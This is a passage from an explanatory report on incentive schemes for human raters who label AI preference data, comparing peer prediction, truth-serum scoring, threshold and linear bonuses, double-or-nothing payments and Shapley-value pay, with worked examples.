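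Suppose everyone knows that raters choose the long answer on 80% of pairs. A rater who prefers the short answer on a particular pair takes this as a sign that it is unusually good, and so expects only 70% of the others to choose the long one. A rater who prefers the long answer expects 82.5% to choose it. The company knows all this and converts each label into the matching forecast, p. It then pays, in dollars,

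1 − (x − p)²

where x is 1 if another rater chose the long answer and 0 if that rater chose the short one. The last column shows what our rater, who prefers the short answer, can expect to earn.

| Label | Forecast for the long answer | Pay if the other rater chose long | Pay if the other rater chose short | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (honest) | 70% | 91 cents | 51 cents | 79.0 cents |
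| Long (dishonest) | 82.5% | 96.9 cents | 31.9 cents | 77.4 cents |

Honesty now pays slightly more, even though most colleagues will disagree. The company can widen the 1.6-cent gap by raising all the payments. However, it has to know what raters believe beforehand and how their own preference changes those beliefs, and Lehmann thinks a company is unlikely to know this in most real applications. If raters all skip the reading and report "long" every time, each still earns 97 cents a pair, compared with an average of 84 cents for honest raters.

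*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a scoring method in which raters report their beliefs, so nobody has to know them in advance. Each rater gives a label and estimates how many others will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than raters collectively predicted.

Suppose 30% of raters prefer the short answer and predict that 30% of all raters will choose it, while the other raters predict 17.5%. The average prediction is about 21%, so the short answer is more common than predicted and the long one is less common. Prelec's score for choosing an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by the geometric average of its predicted shares. Raters who chose the short answer get +0.38, and those who chose the long one get −0.12. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. In theory, honest answers should score best because people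 who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do. They therefore expect others to underestimate it, even when they know they are in the minority.

The original method needs many raters per pair, whereas HelpSteer3 used three to five. Later versions work with two or three, but raters still answer an extra question about every pair. The theory also assumes that all raters start with the same beliefs, but Lehmann notes that published datasets show people starting with very different ones. With this method too, raters who coordinate can earn at least as much as honest ones.

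### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a payment for raters who choose how much effort to make. It compares two raters' agreement on a shared pair with how often they would agree by chance, judging from their labels on other pairs. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give a general formula for rules of this type. With two possible labels, it is

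payment = M − (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)

where M is 1 if the raters match on the shared pair and 0 if they don't. The shares f₁ and f₂ are how often one rater chose the first and second answers on pairs the other did not see, and g₁ and g₂ are the same shares for the other rater.

Suppose one rater chose the first answer on 6 of 10 such pairs and the other on 7 of 10. They would agree by chance with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. If the full bonus is $1, each gains 46 cents for a match and loses 54 cents for a mismatch. Two raters who always click on the first answer earn nothing, because they would also match every time by chance, and raters who flip coins earn nothing on average.

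Under the effort model of Liu and colleagues, two careful raters judging pairs that split 90 to 10 each earn an average of 32 cents per shared pair, if the company randomises the order of the answers. A rater who takes care over only half the pairs earns 16 cents. But a fully careful rater also earns 16 cents if their colleagues take care over only half, so the reward for effort shrinks when others make less effort.

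Raters paid for agreeing with one another would earn as much if they all reported the opposite of their preferences as they would if they all reported honestly. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proved that a large class of payment rules cannot pay more for honest reports than for this kind of relabelling unless the company knows the raters' starting beliefs. Raters have no obvious reason to coordinate on reversed labels, so this problem matters less in practice than a shortcut that saves them time.

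Choosing the longer answer is such a shortcut. If all raters do it and the order of the answers is random, they agree every time, but chance agreement under the formula is still only 50%. They therefore earn 50 cents a pair, compared with 32 cents for reading carefully.

The company could remove this shortcut by recording labels as "longer" and "shorter" instead of "first" and "second". Raters who always choose the longer answer would earn nothing. The change would also protect the rater who prefers the short history of the bed. That rater expects 30% of colleagues to choose the shorter answer on this pair, compared with 20% on a typical pair. Over many payments, each label counts once towards matching and once towards the chance estimate, so an honest label is worth 30 − 20 = 10 cents and a dishonest one 70 − 80 = −10 cents. With labels recorded as "first" and "second", the honest label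 would be worth −20 cents and the dishonest one 20 cents. These figures follow from the formula, but the change does not seem to have been tried on raters. It would also leave other shortcuts open, such as choosing the answer with more bullet points.

### Three linked comparisons

Rules that subtract chance agreement treat all pairs of answers as interchangeable before anyone reads them. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, object that comparisons are linked. A rater who prefers answer 1 to answer 2, and answer 2 to answer 3, will probably prefer answer 1 to answer 3. Their method uses this link to calculate the payment.

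Suppose Ana compares answers 1 and 2 to a prompt, Ben compares answers 3 and 2, and Carl compares answers 3 and 1. Each label counts as +1 if the rater chose the answer named first here and −1 otherwise. Ana's payment is

(Ana × Ben) − (Ana × Carl)

Ana gains for matching Ben's label and loses for matching Carl's. If she prefers answer 1 to answer 2, answer 1 is probably strong and answer 2 is probably weak, so answer 3 is likely to lose to answer 1 and beat answer 2. Ben is therefore more likely than Carl to match her label.

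| Ben chooses | Carl chooses | What the three labels imply if Ana chooses answer 1 | Ana's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 3 | Answer 1 | 1 beats 3, which beats 2 | +$2 |
| Answer 3 | Answer 3 | 3 beats both others | $0 |
| Answer 2 | Answer 1 | 3 loses to both others | $0 |
| Answer 2 | Answer 3 | A circle: 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 1 | −$2 |

Ana loses money only when the three labels form a circle, and a dishonest label makes a circle more likely. If all raters shared the same ranking and never made mistakes, answer 3 would fall between the other two a third of the time, so Ana would earn 67 cents on average for an honest label and lose 67 cents for a reversed one. If Ben and Carl label at random, her expected payment is zero. The company can avoid negative payments by adding a fixed amount to each one. Chen and colleagues suggest adding $1, but the lowest payment is −$2, so the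 company would have to add $2.

The proof that honesty pays depends on strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if 70% of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and 60% prefer answer 2 to answer 3, then more than 70% must prefer answer 1 to answer 3. The Bradley-Terry formula satisfies this condition and gives 78%. The proof also assumes that raters have similar tastes and that nobody can tell which answer is likely to win before reading them. Under these assumptions, each rater earns the most by being honest if the others are honest. Raters also earn more when they are all honest than when they all follow any other strategy, except reversing every label.

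Chen and colleagues tested the payment on a Japanese dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. Their main analysis used 249 women from a similar age group and region, chosen because they were more likely to have similar tastes. They treated the recorded rankings as honest and calculated what each person would have earned, averaged over 100 random draws. About 76% would have received a positive payment, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Among all 5,000 people, the figure was 78.5%. The average payment was 0.14, about a fifth of the 0.67 that a perfectly shared ranking would produce. The payment still favoured honest answers even though the data broke the assumption of strong transitivity fairly often: it held for only 69% of the possible sets of three sushi types in the main group.

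The researchers also adapted the rule to Last.fm, a music site whose users list friends. The question was whether each of 1,892 users listened to a given artist. A user gains for matching a friend's answer and loses for matching the answer of someone who is not a friend. For Lady Gaga, 76% of users would have received a positive payment, and the average payment was 0.37, compared with nearly zero for random answers. For the Beatles, the average was 0.14. Nobody in either dataset was working for these payments, so the results don't show how people would have responded to the rule.

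The sushi version requires at least three answers to each prompt. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine per prompt for InstructGPT, but the HelpSteer example about beds has only two. Adding the linked comparisons could multiply the number of pairs by up to six.

### When simple agreement is enough

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) returns to simple agreement and examines when rewarding it works. Each rater ranks several answers, and the ranking is compared with every other rater's. The rater gains one point for each pair of answers that both rankings put in the same order and loses one for each pair they put in opposite orders. A rater who ranks three answers A, B, C scores one point against a rater who ranks them A, C, B, because they agree on two pairs and disagree on one. With only two answers, this is the matching bonus plus a penalty for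 a mismatch.

Raters do best under this rule by ranking honestly if their opinions are imperfect judgments of one underlying ranking, and if no answer seems more likely to win before anyone reads it. A rater who prefers the short history of the bed then has good reason to think that most others will too. The theory allows some raters to be more accurate than others, but it assumes that no rater expects, say, 70% of colleagues to disagree. An honest ranking also gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as a dishonest one, so the result holds whatever the rater's attitude to risk.

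One proposal to stop raters from all submitting the same fixed ranking is to shuffle and rephrase the answers separately for each rater. Shuffling prevents raters from agreeing simply by all choosing the first answer. Rephrasing makes answers harder to identify by their wording, but raters can usually still recognize a long answer by its length. It also means that raters judge text the model did not write.

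They tested the rule on simulated raters and on the sushi rankings. As in the earlier sushi test, nobody was paid. The recorded sushi rankings mostly scored higher than random ones, though not at every point in the distribution. Swapping neighbouring items in a person's ranking lowered their score, and more swaps lowered it further.

### Experiments with people

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. In each of many rounds of a game, MTurk workers privately saw one of two signals, reported one, and were paid according to other players' reports. The screen showed what each combination of reports would pay. According to Lehmann, workers soon began to coordinate on false reports that paid more than honest ones. A comparison group on fixed pay reported more truthfully, so in this game peer prediction made the data worse.

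Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, object that reporting a signal took little effort and that nobody told the workers honesty could also be an equilibrium, which a real company would want to do. Lehmann adds that the many repeated rounds made coordination easy to learn. Fixed pay also had an advantage because being truthful took no effort, and it would lose that advantage when raters must read two long answers. These are good reasons not to apply the result directly to preference labelling. But preference raters judge many pairs over months and may talk to one another, so they too can learn what pays.

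Other studies were more favourable. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2021) in which 1,284 people from Prolific made ten forecasts. Some were told they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a group with an excellent record. They were more accurate than people on flat pay and not significantly less accurate than people paid according to what happened. But predicting an expert group's forecasts is closer to matching trusted answers than to agreeing with ordinary raters, because ordinary raters could not assume that their colleagues were right.

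In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) report that peer prediction and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, performed similarly on a public polling platform. Shaw, Horton and Chen found that accuracy improved when workers were told they would earn most by being truthful, a promise backed by a Bayesian truth serum.

It is hard to tell whether results like theirs come from the payment formula or from the promise. Lehmann uses the term "intimidation method" for making such a promise without explaining the formula, and finds that it works fairly reliably. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people said they would hypothetically donate 77% of their earnings, while those who really had to pay gave 44%. A hypothetical group that received the promise said 47%. Another of their experiments is better evidence for the formula itself, because people saw their scores but received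 no promise, and they still claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on.

A company should be cautious about making this promise, because it holds only if other raters are honest and the theory's assumptions are true. Raters who found a better-paid strategy might distrust the company's other instructions. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too limited to recommend using these mechanisms in practice yet, and suggests developing simpler ones that people can understand.

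### A few trusted checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that no payment based only on raters' reports can reliably ensure that raters earn the most by judging carefully and reporting honestly. Besides an answer's quality, raters see its length and layout, which take no effort to compare and are the same for everyone. A payment rule that works without knowing how opinions are distributed cannot distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length. For any such rule, the researchers show that in some situations all raters are better off judging by these superficial features.

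They propose comparing a random share of labels with those of a trusted evaluator and paying a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose reading a pair carefully costs a rater 40 cents' worth of effort, and a checked label earns $10 if it matches the expert's. Where careful raters and the expert each favour the same answer 90% of the time, a careful rater matches the expert 82% of the time. A rater who goes by length matches 50% of the time, if length has nothing to do with quality. If the company checks a share s of the labels, reading pays when

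s × (0.82 − 0.50) × $10 ≥ $0.40

so the company must check at least one label in eight.

Suppose the company also pays $2 for matching a colleague on unchecked pairs. If all the colleagues choose by length, a rater who reads will match them only half the time and lose an average of $1 per unchecked pair. The company would have to check a third of the labels to make reading the better choice for that rater. It would have to check 21% even to make careful reading better than choosing by length for the group as a whole. The agreement bonus therefore makes the checks less effective. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that the same is true, under fairly mild conditions, of every general-purpose peer-prediction rule that they knew of.

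The proof counts only the cost of checks and treats rewards as free, an assumption that fits school grades better than wages. In the example, checking one label in eight would cost about $1 a pair in bonuses, on top of the expert's time. The trusted label must also reflect what the company wants. Gold questions can supply such labels for clear-cut pairs, but on matters of taste a rater would learn to copy the expert.

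Supporters of peer prediction have mostly accepted the argument about shortcuts. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) calls it a modelling limitation and treats it as separate from the paper's main problem, which was that early rules paid more for uninformative answers than for honest ones. The 2026 work on rankings also lists such "cheap signals" as a limitation and gives the example of people who rank peer reviews by the authors' institutions.

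De Alfaro and colleagues (2015), as described by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, combined the two approaches by putting students who grade one another into layers. Teachers check the top layer, and peer comparisons provide the incentives in the layers below. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, so does each layer beneath it, and honesty is the only equilibrium. But everyone must know which layer they are in. A labelling company could try this with senior raters at the top, though the scheme would still reward raters for sharing the tastes of those above them.

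### What happens to minority preferences

If 30% of raters prefer the short history of the bed and all report honestly, a reward model that fits their labels scores the long one 0.85 higher. If half of that minority hides its preference to earn a matching bonus, the split becomes 85 to 15 and the gap grows to 1.73. If all of them hide it, the labels contain no sign that anyone preferred the short one.

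This does the most harm when the company wants to know what people prefer. The table shows which label would earn the most for a rater who expects to be outvoted.

| Payment rule | Best-paid label for a rater who expects to be outvoted |
|---|---|
| Matching bonus | The majority's |
| Peer prediction | Their own, if the company knows what raters believe |
| Bayesian truth serum | Their own, if there are many raters with the same starting beliefs |
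| Chance agreement subtracted, labels recorded as "first" and "second" | The majority's |
| Chance agreement subtracted, labels recorded as "longer" and "shorter" | Their own, if length is the reason they expect to be outvoted |
| Three linked comparisons, or agreement on rankings | Usually the majority's, because the theory assumes raters do not expect to be outvoted |
| Trusted checks with flat pay for the rest | The one they expect the expert to choose |

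Rules that protect an occasional minority opinion can still penalise raters whose tastes consistently differ from the majority's. Suppose 80% of raters like detailed answers and 20% like brief ones, and the company records labels as "first" or "second" and subtracts chance agreement when calculating pay. On pairs where the two groups disagree, a rater who likes brief answers matches a random colleague 20% of the time and loses an average of 30 cents a pair. The same rater would gain an average of 30 cents by pretending to like detail. Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge a similar problem with linked comparisons when tastes are polarised. Their example is a buyer who wants the newest phone technology but whose payment depends on two people who care about price and ease of use.

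The sushi results don't show how serious this is. About a fifth of the 5,000 people would have earned zero or a negative amount for rankings that were presumably honest. Unusual tastes may explain some of these cases, but bad luck may also explain some, because there were only 100 random draws per person.

A company could instead compare each rater with others who have similar tastes, as the Last.fm rule does with friends. It would first have to find out which raters have similar tastes without relying on labels that they may already have adjusted to earn more.

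Asking raters to predict one another's choices can also be useful without a bonus. Prelec, Seung and McCoy, whose work MIT News reported, used such predictions to choose the answer that was more popular than people expected, rather than the most popular one. This reduced errors by 21.3% compared with majority voting on questions that included general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. The method can find the right answer when only a minority knows it. Matters of taste have no right answer, and a company that wants to represent both the majority and the minority would have to keep their labels separate.

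## Should a bonus be all-or-nothing or rise with quality?

A company that pays raters for quality has to decide how a rater's score, such as the share of repeated pairs labeled the same way both times, determines the bonus. A threshold bonus pays a fixed sum to every rater who reaches a set score, while a linear bonus increases by the same amount with each extra point. The arguments for each come almost entirely from contract theory, and nobody appears to have tested the two against each other on preference raters.

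### The contract problem

In the model of Liu and colleagues, a rater who is paid w and takes care over a share η of the items ends up with

G(w) − E(η)

where G is the value of the money to the rater and E is the burden of effort. The company ends up with V(η) − w, where V is the value of the labels. To accept the job, the rater must expect G(w) − E(η) to be at least as good as the alternatives, which economists call the participation condition.

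Suppose a rater could earn $10 elsewhere in the time a batch of comparisons takes. Working at care level η adds an effort cost of 2.5η² dollars for the rater, and each percentage point of care is worth 4 cents to the company. Ideally, the company can see η and require a particular level. It should require 80%, because going from 79% to 80% costs the rater about 4 cents and each further point costs more. The company then pays $11.60, which covers $10 for the rater's time and $1.60 for the effort.

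In reality the company sees only the score. If careful raters waver as before (d = 0.2), the chance of matching labels on a repeated pair is 0.5 + 0.4η. A linear bonus of $10 times the match rate therefore gives the rater, on average and after effort,

$5 + $4η − $2.5η²

which is highest at η = 0.8. The bonus averages $8.20, so with a base payment of $3.40 the company pays $11.60 in all, the same as in the ideal case. Raising the bonus to $12.50 times the match rate would bring η up to 1, but the company would lose by it. The last 20 points of care are worth 80 cents to the company and cost the rater 90 cents.

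This calculation assumes a risk-neutral rater, who cares only about average pay. Liu and colleagues point out that for such a rater, the linear bonus reaches the ideal even if the company repeats a single pair. Luck affects what the rater earns on a particular batch without changing the incentive to take care.

### Why uncertain pay costs more

Most people would rather have a guaranteed sum than a gamble with the same average. Suppose a rater values a payment of $w at √w. A guaranteed $81 is worth 9 to this rater. An even chance of $49 or $121 is also worth 9, because the average of 7 and 11 is 9. The gamble costs the company $85 on average, so the company pays $4 more and the rater is no better off. An even chance of $25 or $169 is also worth 9, but it costs $97 on average. Doubling the gap between the two payments, from $72 to $144, quadruples the extra cost, from $4 to $16.

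For small gambles, the extra cost is roughly proportional to the variance of pay, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Under the linear bonus, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of checks. At 80% care, the $10 bonus has a standard deviation of 77 cents with 25 repeated pairs and 38 cents with 100, so four times as many pairs cuts the variance to a quarter.

A poor measure of care makes pay riskier. If the company used expert checks with c = 0.3 instead of repeats, extra care would raise the score less, and the bonus would have to be $26.67 times the agreement rate to produce 80% care. With 25 checks, the standard deviation of the bonus would be $2.59. Its variance would be about 11 times as large as with the same number of repeats, so the company would need about 11 times as many expert checks as repeats to expose the rater to the same risk.

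### What happens near the pass mark

Now suppose the company pays a $5 bonus to raters who give matching labels on at least 76% of repeated pairs. A rater who labels 65% of items carefully would match at that rate on average. The table shows how much more pay a rater can expect for carefully labeling each additional 10% of items, with the $10 linear bonus for comparison.

| Care rises from | Cost of the extra effort | Linear bonus | Threshold: 19 of 25 pairs | Threshold: 76 of 100 pairs |
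|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 22.5 cents | 40 cents | 70 cents | 47 cents |
| 50% to 60% | 27.5 cents | 40 cents | 87 cents | 129 cents |
| 60% to 70% | 32.5 cents | 40 cents | 91 cents | 180 cents |
| 70% to 80% | 37.5 cents | 40 cents | 77 cents | 109 cents |
| 80% to 90% | 42.5 cents | 40 cents | 49 cents | 24 cents |
| 90% to 100% | 47.5 cents | 40 cents | 21 cents | 1 cent |

The linear bonus pays the same for every equal gain in accuracy. The threshold bonus pays most for gains near the pass mark, and checking more pairs concentrates the reward there. With 100 checked pairs, a rater who is 90% accurate is already almost certain to pass and would earn a cent more on average by reaching 100%.

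Better measurement can therefore lead raters to take less care. If the company keeps the bonus and the percentage mark the same, the rater's best choice is 87% care with 25 repeated pairs, 82% with 100 and 73% with 1,000. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe the same process in general terms. A more precise test lets the rater save effort with little risk to the bonus, so effort falls towards the minimum needed to pass.

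The company can respond by changing the terms. A bonus of $3.11 for at least 19 matches on 25 pairs makes 80% care the rater's best choice, as does $2.49 for at least 77 matches on 100 pairs. But the pass mark has to be close enough to the rater's usual score that taking a little less care noticeably lowers the chance of passing. Some raters who take the right amount of care will therefore fail through bad luck, about 15% of them with 25 pairs and 8% with 100.

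The mark can also be too high. If the company required 20 matches out of 25 and set the bonus at $2.16, the last bit of effort at 80% care would still just pay for itself. But the rater would earn an average of only $1.54 for $1.60 worth of effort, so they would do better to guess at random throughout.

When raters dislike risk, the main weakness of the threshold bonus is that pay varies more than under the linear bonus. At 80% care, the variance is about twice as high with 25 checked pairs and three times as high with 100. Both bonuses become less risky as the company checks more pairs, but the linear bonus's risk falls faster.

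### How quickly each bonus approaches the ideal

Liu and colleagues prove this pattern for large numbers of checks. They measure the shortfall, the difference between what the company gains in the ideal case and what it gains when it can only see the score. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

1/√(n log n) for the best threshold bonus, and 1/n for the best linear bonus.

Going from 100 checks to 10,000 therefore divides the shortfall by about 14 under a threshold bonus and by 100 under a linear one. No contract can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n, because the company has to make 80% care more attractive than 79%, and the evidence separating such close levels grows only in proportion to n. A more complicated contract could still have a smaller shortfall than the linear one at any given n, because the proof concerns only the rate.

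These results are theoretical. In simulations using estimated preference probabilities from four datasets, Liu and colleagues found that the linear bonus closed the gap faster, but the simulations relied on assumptions about the rater's attitudes to risk and effort. Liu, Cai and colleagues later showed that the slow rate for threshold bonuses holds not just for counting matches but for a wide class of tests in which the company estimates the rater's care and compares the estimate with a threshold.

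An earlier result supports threshold bonuses instead. *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) models workers in general who choose from a limited number of actions. In this model, the shortfall under a threshold bonus shrinks exponentially, with each additional check removing roughly the same percentage of what remains. No contract does better than a threshold bonus, and linear pay does much worse.

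Whether an all-or-nothing bonus is better depends on which levels of care the rater can choose. Suppose our rater can take care over only 50% or 80% of items, and the higher level costs 97.5 cents more in effort. With 100 repeated pairs, the company can offer $1.58 for at least 72 matches. A rater at 80% care passes 99.5% of the time and one at 50% passes 38% of the time, which is just enough of a difference to make the extra effort worthwhile. The careful rater's pay is almost certain, and its variance is about an eighth of what it would be under a linear bonus that gave the same incentive.

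This offer no longer works if the rater can choose any level of care. A rater at 80% can take slightly less care and still pass nearly every time, so the rater's best choice falls to about 66%. The lenient mark was safe in the two-level case because the rater could choose only 80% or 50%.

Frick and colleagues recommend making the threshold for a bonus as lenient as possible while still giving workers a reason to choose the right action. With plenty of data, the main waste comes from workers who do the right thing but miss the bonus. They cite a survey of firms that use bonuses, in which the most common answer was that 75 to 100% of workers received one. That is consistent with lenient thresholds, although firms could have other reasons for paying most workers a bonus.

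They also acknowledge that one cannot tell from a rate of improvement which contract is better at a particular n, so they work through an example with two possible actions. In that example, a lenient threshold comes close to the ideal with a moderate amount of data and clearly beats linear pay.

Liu and colleagues reconcile the two results by imagining levels of care spaced at equal intervals, which become harder to tell apart as the spacing shrinks. Cutting the spacing from 10 percentage points to 1 means the company needs about 100 times as many checks for the same precision. They consider continuous effort more natural for labelling, since a rater can always skim one more pair. That seems right for someone who gets tired or bored. But a rater who reads either everything or nothing is closer to Frick and colleagues' model, and a lenient threshold would work well for that rater.

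The proofreaders in the study by Ho and colleagues found fewer errors when they could see that the target was low, possibly because they put in less effort. That task had right answers, though, and nobody compared the threshold with a linear bonus.

A company can also choose a middle option with a few bonus levels. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018) studies employers who sort performance into several grades and pay a different wage for each when monitoring is costly. For raters, three or four bonus levels would reward extra care over more of the quality range than a single cutoff would, and would be easier to explain than a formula.

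### Double or nothing

These contracts assume that the rater labels every pair. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, let workers skip a question and designed a payment that makes them do so when they are unsure. The payment depends on gold questions hidden among the others. It starts at a set amount, and for each gold question the company multiplies it by

- 1/T if the answer is right
- 1 if the worker skipped the question
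- 0 if the answer is wrong.

T is the confidence level the company requires. Skipping a question leaves the payment unchanged, while answering it multiplies the payment by p/T on average, where p is the worker's probability of being right. Answering therefore raises the expected payment only if p is greater than T.

With T = 0.75, three gold questions and a starting amount of $2.70, each right answer multiplies the payment by 4/3, so it rises to $3.60, then $4.80, then $6.40. Answering a question raises the expected payment by a fifth if the rater is 90% sure, but lowers it by a fifth if the rater is only 60% sure, in which case the rater should skip it.

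With two possible answers, T has to be above 0.5. A random guess is right half the time, so on average it pays the same as skipping when T is 0.5 and more than skipping when T is lower.

Under this rule, one wrong gold answer reduces the whole payment to zero. Shah and Zhou prove that it is the only rule that meets two modest conditions. Workers must do best by answering exactly when their confidence exceeds T, and anyone who gets every attempted gold question wrong must receive the minimum payment, taken here as zero. The first condition means that a worker whose confidence is exactly T must expect the same pay from answering and skipping. By the second condition, a worker who gets one gold question wrong and skips another receives zero. If the worker had instead answered the other question with confidence T, the expected pay would also have to be zero, and since pay can't be negative, it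 must be zero even if that answer was right. Repeating the argument for each further question shows that no number of right answers can make up for a wrong one.

The harshness discourages guessing. Someone who guesses all three gold questions in the example earns 80 cents on average. A rule that added up points for each question, with the same maximum and the same T, would pay the guesser $3.20 on average. With ten gold questions, the guesser would still average $3.20 under the additive rule, but less than a cent under double or nothing.

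But honest workers bear much of the risk. With ten gold questions, the 40% of careful raters who miss at least one would lose the whole bonus. A rater who dislikes risk would also skip too many questions. Someone who values money at √w, as in the earlier example, would answer only when about 87% sure instead of 75%. Shah and Zhou show how to adjust the payments for attitudes to risk, but the company would have to know those attitudes.

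Their experiments on MTurk covered nine tasks, including labelling images and transcribing text and speech. For each task, 35 workers received a fixed amount per correct answer, 35 had a skip button and the double-or-nothing payment, and 35 used a version with several levels of confidence. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the total cost was similar or lower in most tasks. Some of the drop in errors is automatic, because people skipped the questions they found hard. A fairer comparison combined several workers' answers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks. The double-or-nothing payment still produced fewer errors in most cases, and in many it at least halved them.

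The experiments can't show how much of the benefit came from the payment formula rather than the skip button, because no group had the button with ordinary pay. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and doubt that workers fully understood the payment after a handful of tasks. They expected moderate changes to the amounts to make little difference.

All nine tasks had correct answers. On preference pairs, a rater who prefers the short history of the bed but thinks there is a 70% chance that the answer key favours the long one would skip at T = 0.75. At T = 0.65, the rater would do best to choose the long one. Either way, the company would not learn the rater's own preference. Skipping would also remove many close pairs from the data unless the company recorded skips as a sign that the answers were hard to separate.

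Double or nothing also doesn't account for the work of becoming confident, which for a preference rater means reading two answers. Suppose the three gold questions are hidden in a batch of 30 pairs. A rater who reads everything and is right 95% of the time expects $5.49, and one who skips everything gets $2.70, so reading adds about 9 cents a pair. The company could raise all the amounts, but it can't just refuse to pay people who skip everything, because Shah and Zhou prove that any rule that does so gives some unsure workers a reason to guess.

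### Assumptions that matter

Whether a linear or a threshold bonus works better depends on whether raters dislike risk. Shah and Zhou think it is reasonable to ignore risk in crowdwork, because workers do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day and good and bad luck soon average out. Liu and colleagues assume that risk does matter to raters. The disagreement matters less when bonuses are small and frequent, as in the examples, than when someone's monthly income depends on a single quality review.

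The company also has to know what care costs the rater. Suppose it expects a cost of 2.5η² dollars and offers either the $10 linear bonus or $2.49 for 77 matches out of 100. The table shows what a risk-neutral rater would do if the real cost were higher.

| Real cost of effort | Care under the linear bonus | Care under the threshold bonus |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5η² | 80% | 80% |
| $3η² | 67% | 79% |
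| $4η² | 50% | None |

A threshold bonus keeps raters near the target if the company slightly misjudges how hard they find careful work, but they give up if the misjudgement is large. With a linear bonus, raters take somewhat less care in both cases but don't give up. This is an advantage for a company that has many different raters and little idea how hard each finds the work.

Raters may also know better than the company how much their scores would improve with effort. *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2011) studies a general model with such private information and finds that the best contracts give a constant payment to some workers with a low chance of success. By the same reasoning, a company might do better to offer some raters a flat rate than to give everyone the same bonus.

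In Liu and colleagues' models, a rater chooses a level of care once for a single batch. Frick and colleagues let workers change their effort, but only occasionally. A rater who can follow their score has more chances to adjust. Suppose the bonus requires 76 matches out of 100, and a rater has 70 after 80 pairs. Flipping a coin for each of the last 20 would be enough 98% of the time. A rater with 55 matches after 80 pairs can no longer earn the bonus. Both have little reason to keep reading, whereas the $10 linear bonus still pays 10 cents for every further match. A company that uses a threshold should therefore avoid showing raters a running score.

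These models also assume that raters choose only how much effort to make. A steeper or smoother payment would not stop a rater from always picking the longer answer, which earns a perfect consistency score.

Finally, both sides must be able to trust the score. Zhu (2018) studies an employer who monitors privately and bases pay on reports the worker can't verify. If the monitoring is imprecise but sensitive to effort, the employer can't credibly promise not to be too tough. Adding such information to a monitoring system that works well can even mean that the best possible contract gives workers no reason to make any effort. Preference raters are in a similar position when their bonus formulas are private.

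## Can raters be paid by whether their labels improve the model?

A label's agreement with an expert, a colleague or the rater's own earlier label is only a proxy for what the company wants, which is a better model. The company could instead measure how much each rater's labels improve the model and pay for that. It would then pay nothing for labels that are consistent but useless, and it would not have to decide in advance what a good label looks like. Most work on this idea is theoretical or uses simulations with data other than preference labels.

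### Dividing up an improvement

The simplest method is to train the model twice, with and without one rater's labels, and pay for the difference. Researchers call this leave-one-out. If V is the score of the trained model on a test set, then

contribution of a rater = V(all labels) − V(all labels except that rater's)

Suppose Ana and Ben give identical labels to the same pairs. The reward model gets 60% of test pairs right without their labels, and 70% with Ana's, Ben's or both. If the company pays each rater by how much accuracy falls when that rater's labels are left out, it pays neither of them, because the other's labels remain, even though it has gained 10 points of accuracy. Several people often judge each pair in a preference dataset, so their labels overlap in a similar though less extreme way.

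Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, recommend dividing credit by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. If raters joined the project one at a time, each could be credited with how much the model improved when they joined. The Shapley value is a rater's average credit over all possible orders of joining. For example, suppose Ana's or Ben's labels alone would improve the model by 10 points, and having both would add nothing more. Whoever joins first gets 10 points and the other gets none, so each averages 5.

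Ghorbani and Zou argue for this rule on grounds of fairness. Data that never changes the score should earn nothing, two sources that always contribute equally should earn the same, and when the score is a sum of several scores, the credit should be the sum of the credits for each. Only the Shapley formula meets all three conditions, up to a constant multiplier. *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Cong, Luo and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition that the whole payment must be shared out, which fixes the multiplier.

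The exact calculation requires training a model for every possible group of raters, and 20 raters can form more than a million groups. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders and stop partway through each one when more data barely changes the score. In three datasets containing wrong labels, the wrong labels were among those with the lowest values. Leave-one-out found them reasonably well for one simple model but did little better than random inspection for the other two.

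The Shapley value has a weakness as a basis for pay because, as *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) points out, data costs nothing to copy. Suppose the company pays $100 for the 10-point improvement, and Ben submits his labels again from a second account. The table also includes the Banzhaf value, which averages a rater's contribution over all possible groups of the other raters, weighting each group equally.

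| Rule | Ana's and Ben's pay, one account each | Ana's and Ben's pay when Ben uses two accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $0 and $0 | $0 and $0 |
| Shapley value | $50 and $50 | $33 and $67 |
| Banzhaf value | $50 and $50 | $25 and $50 |

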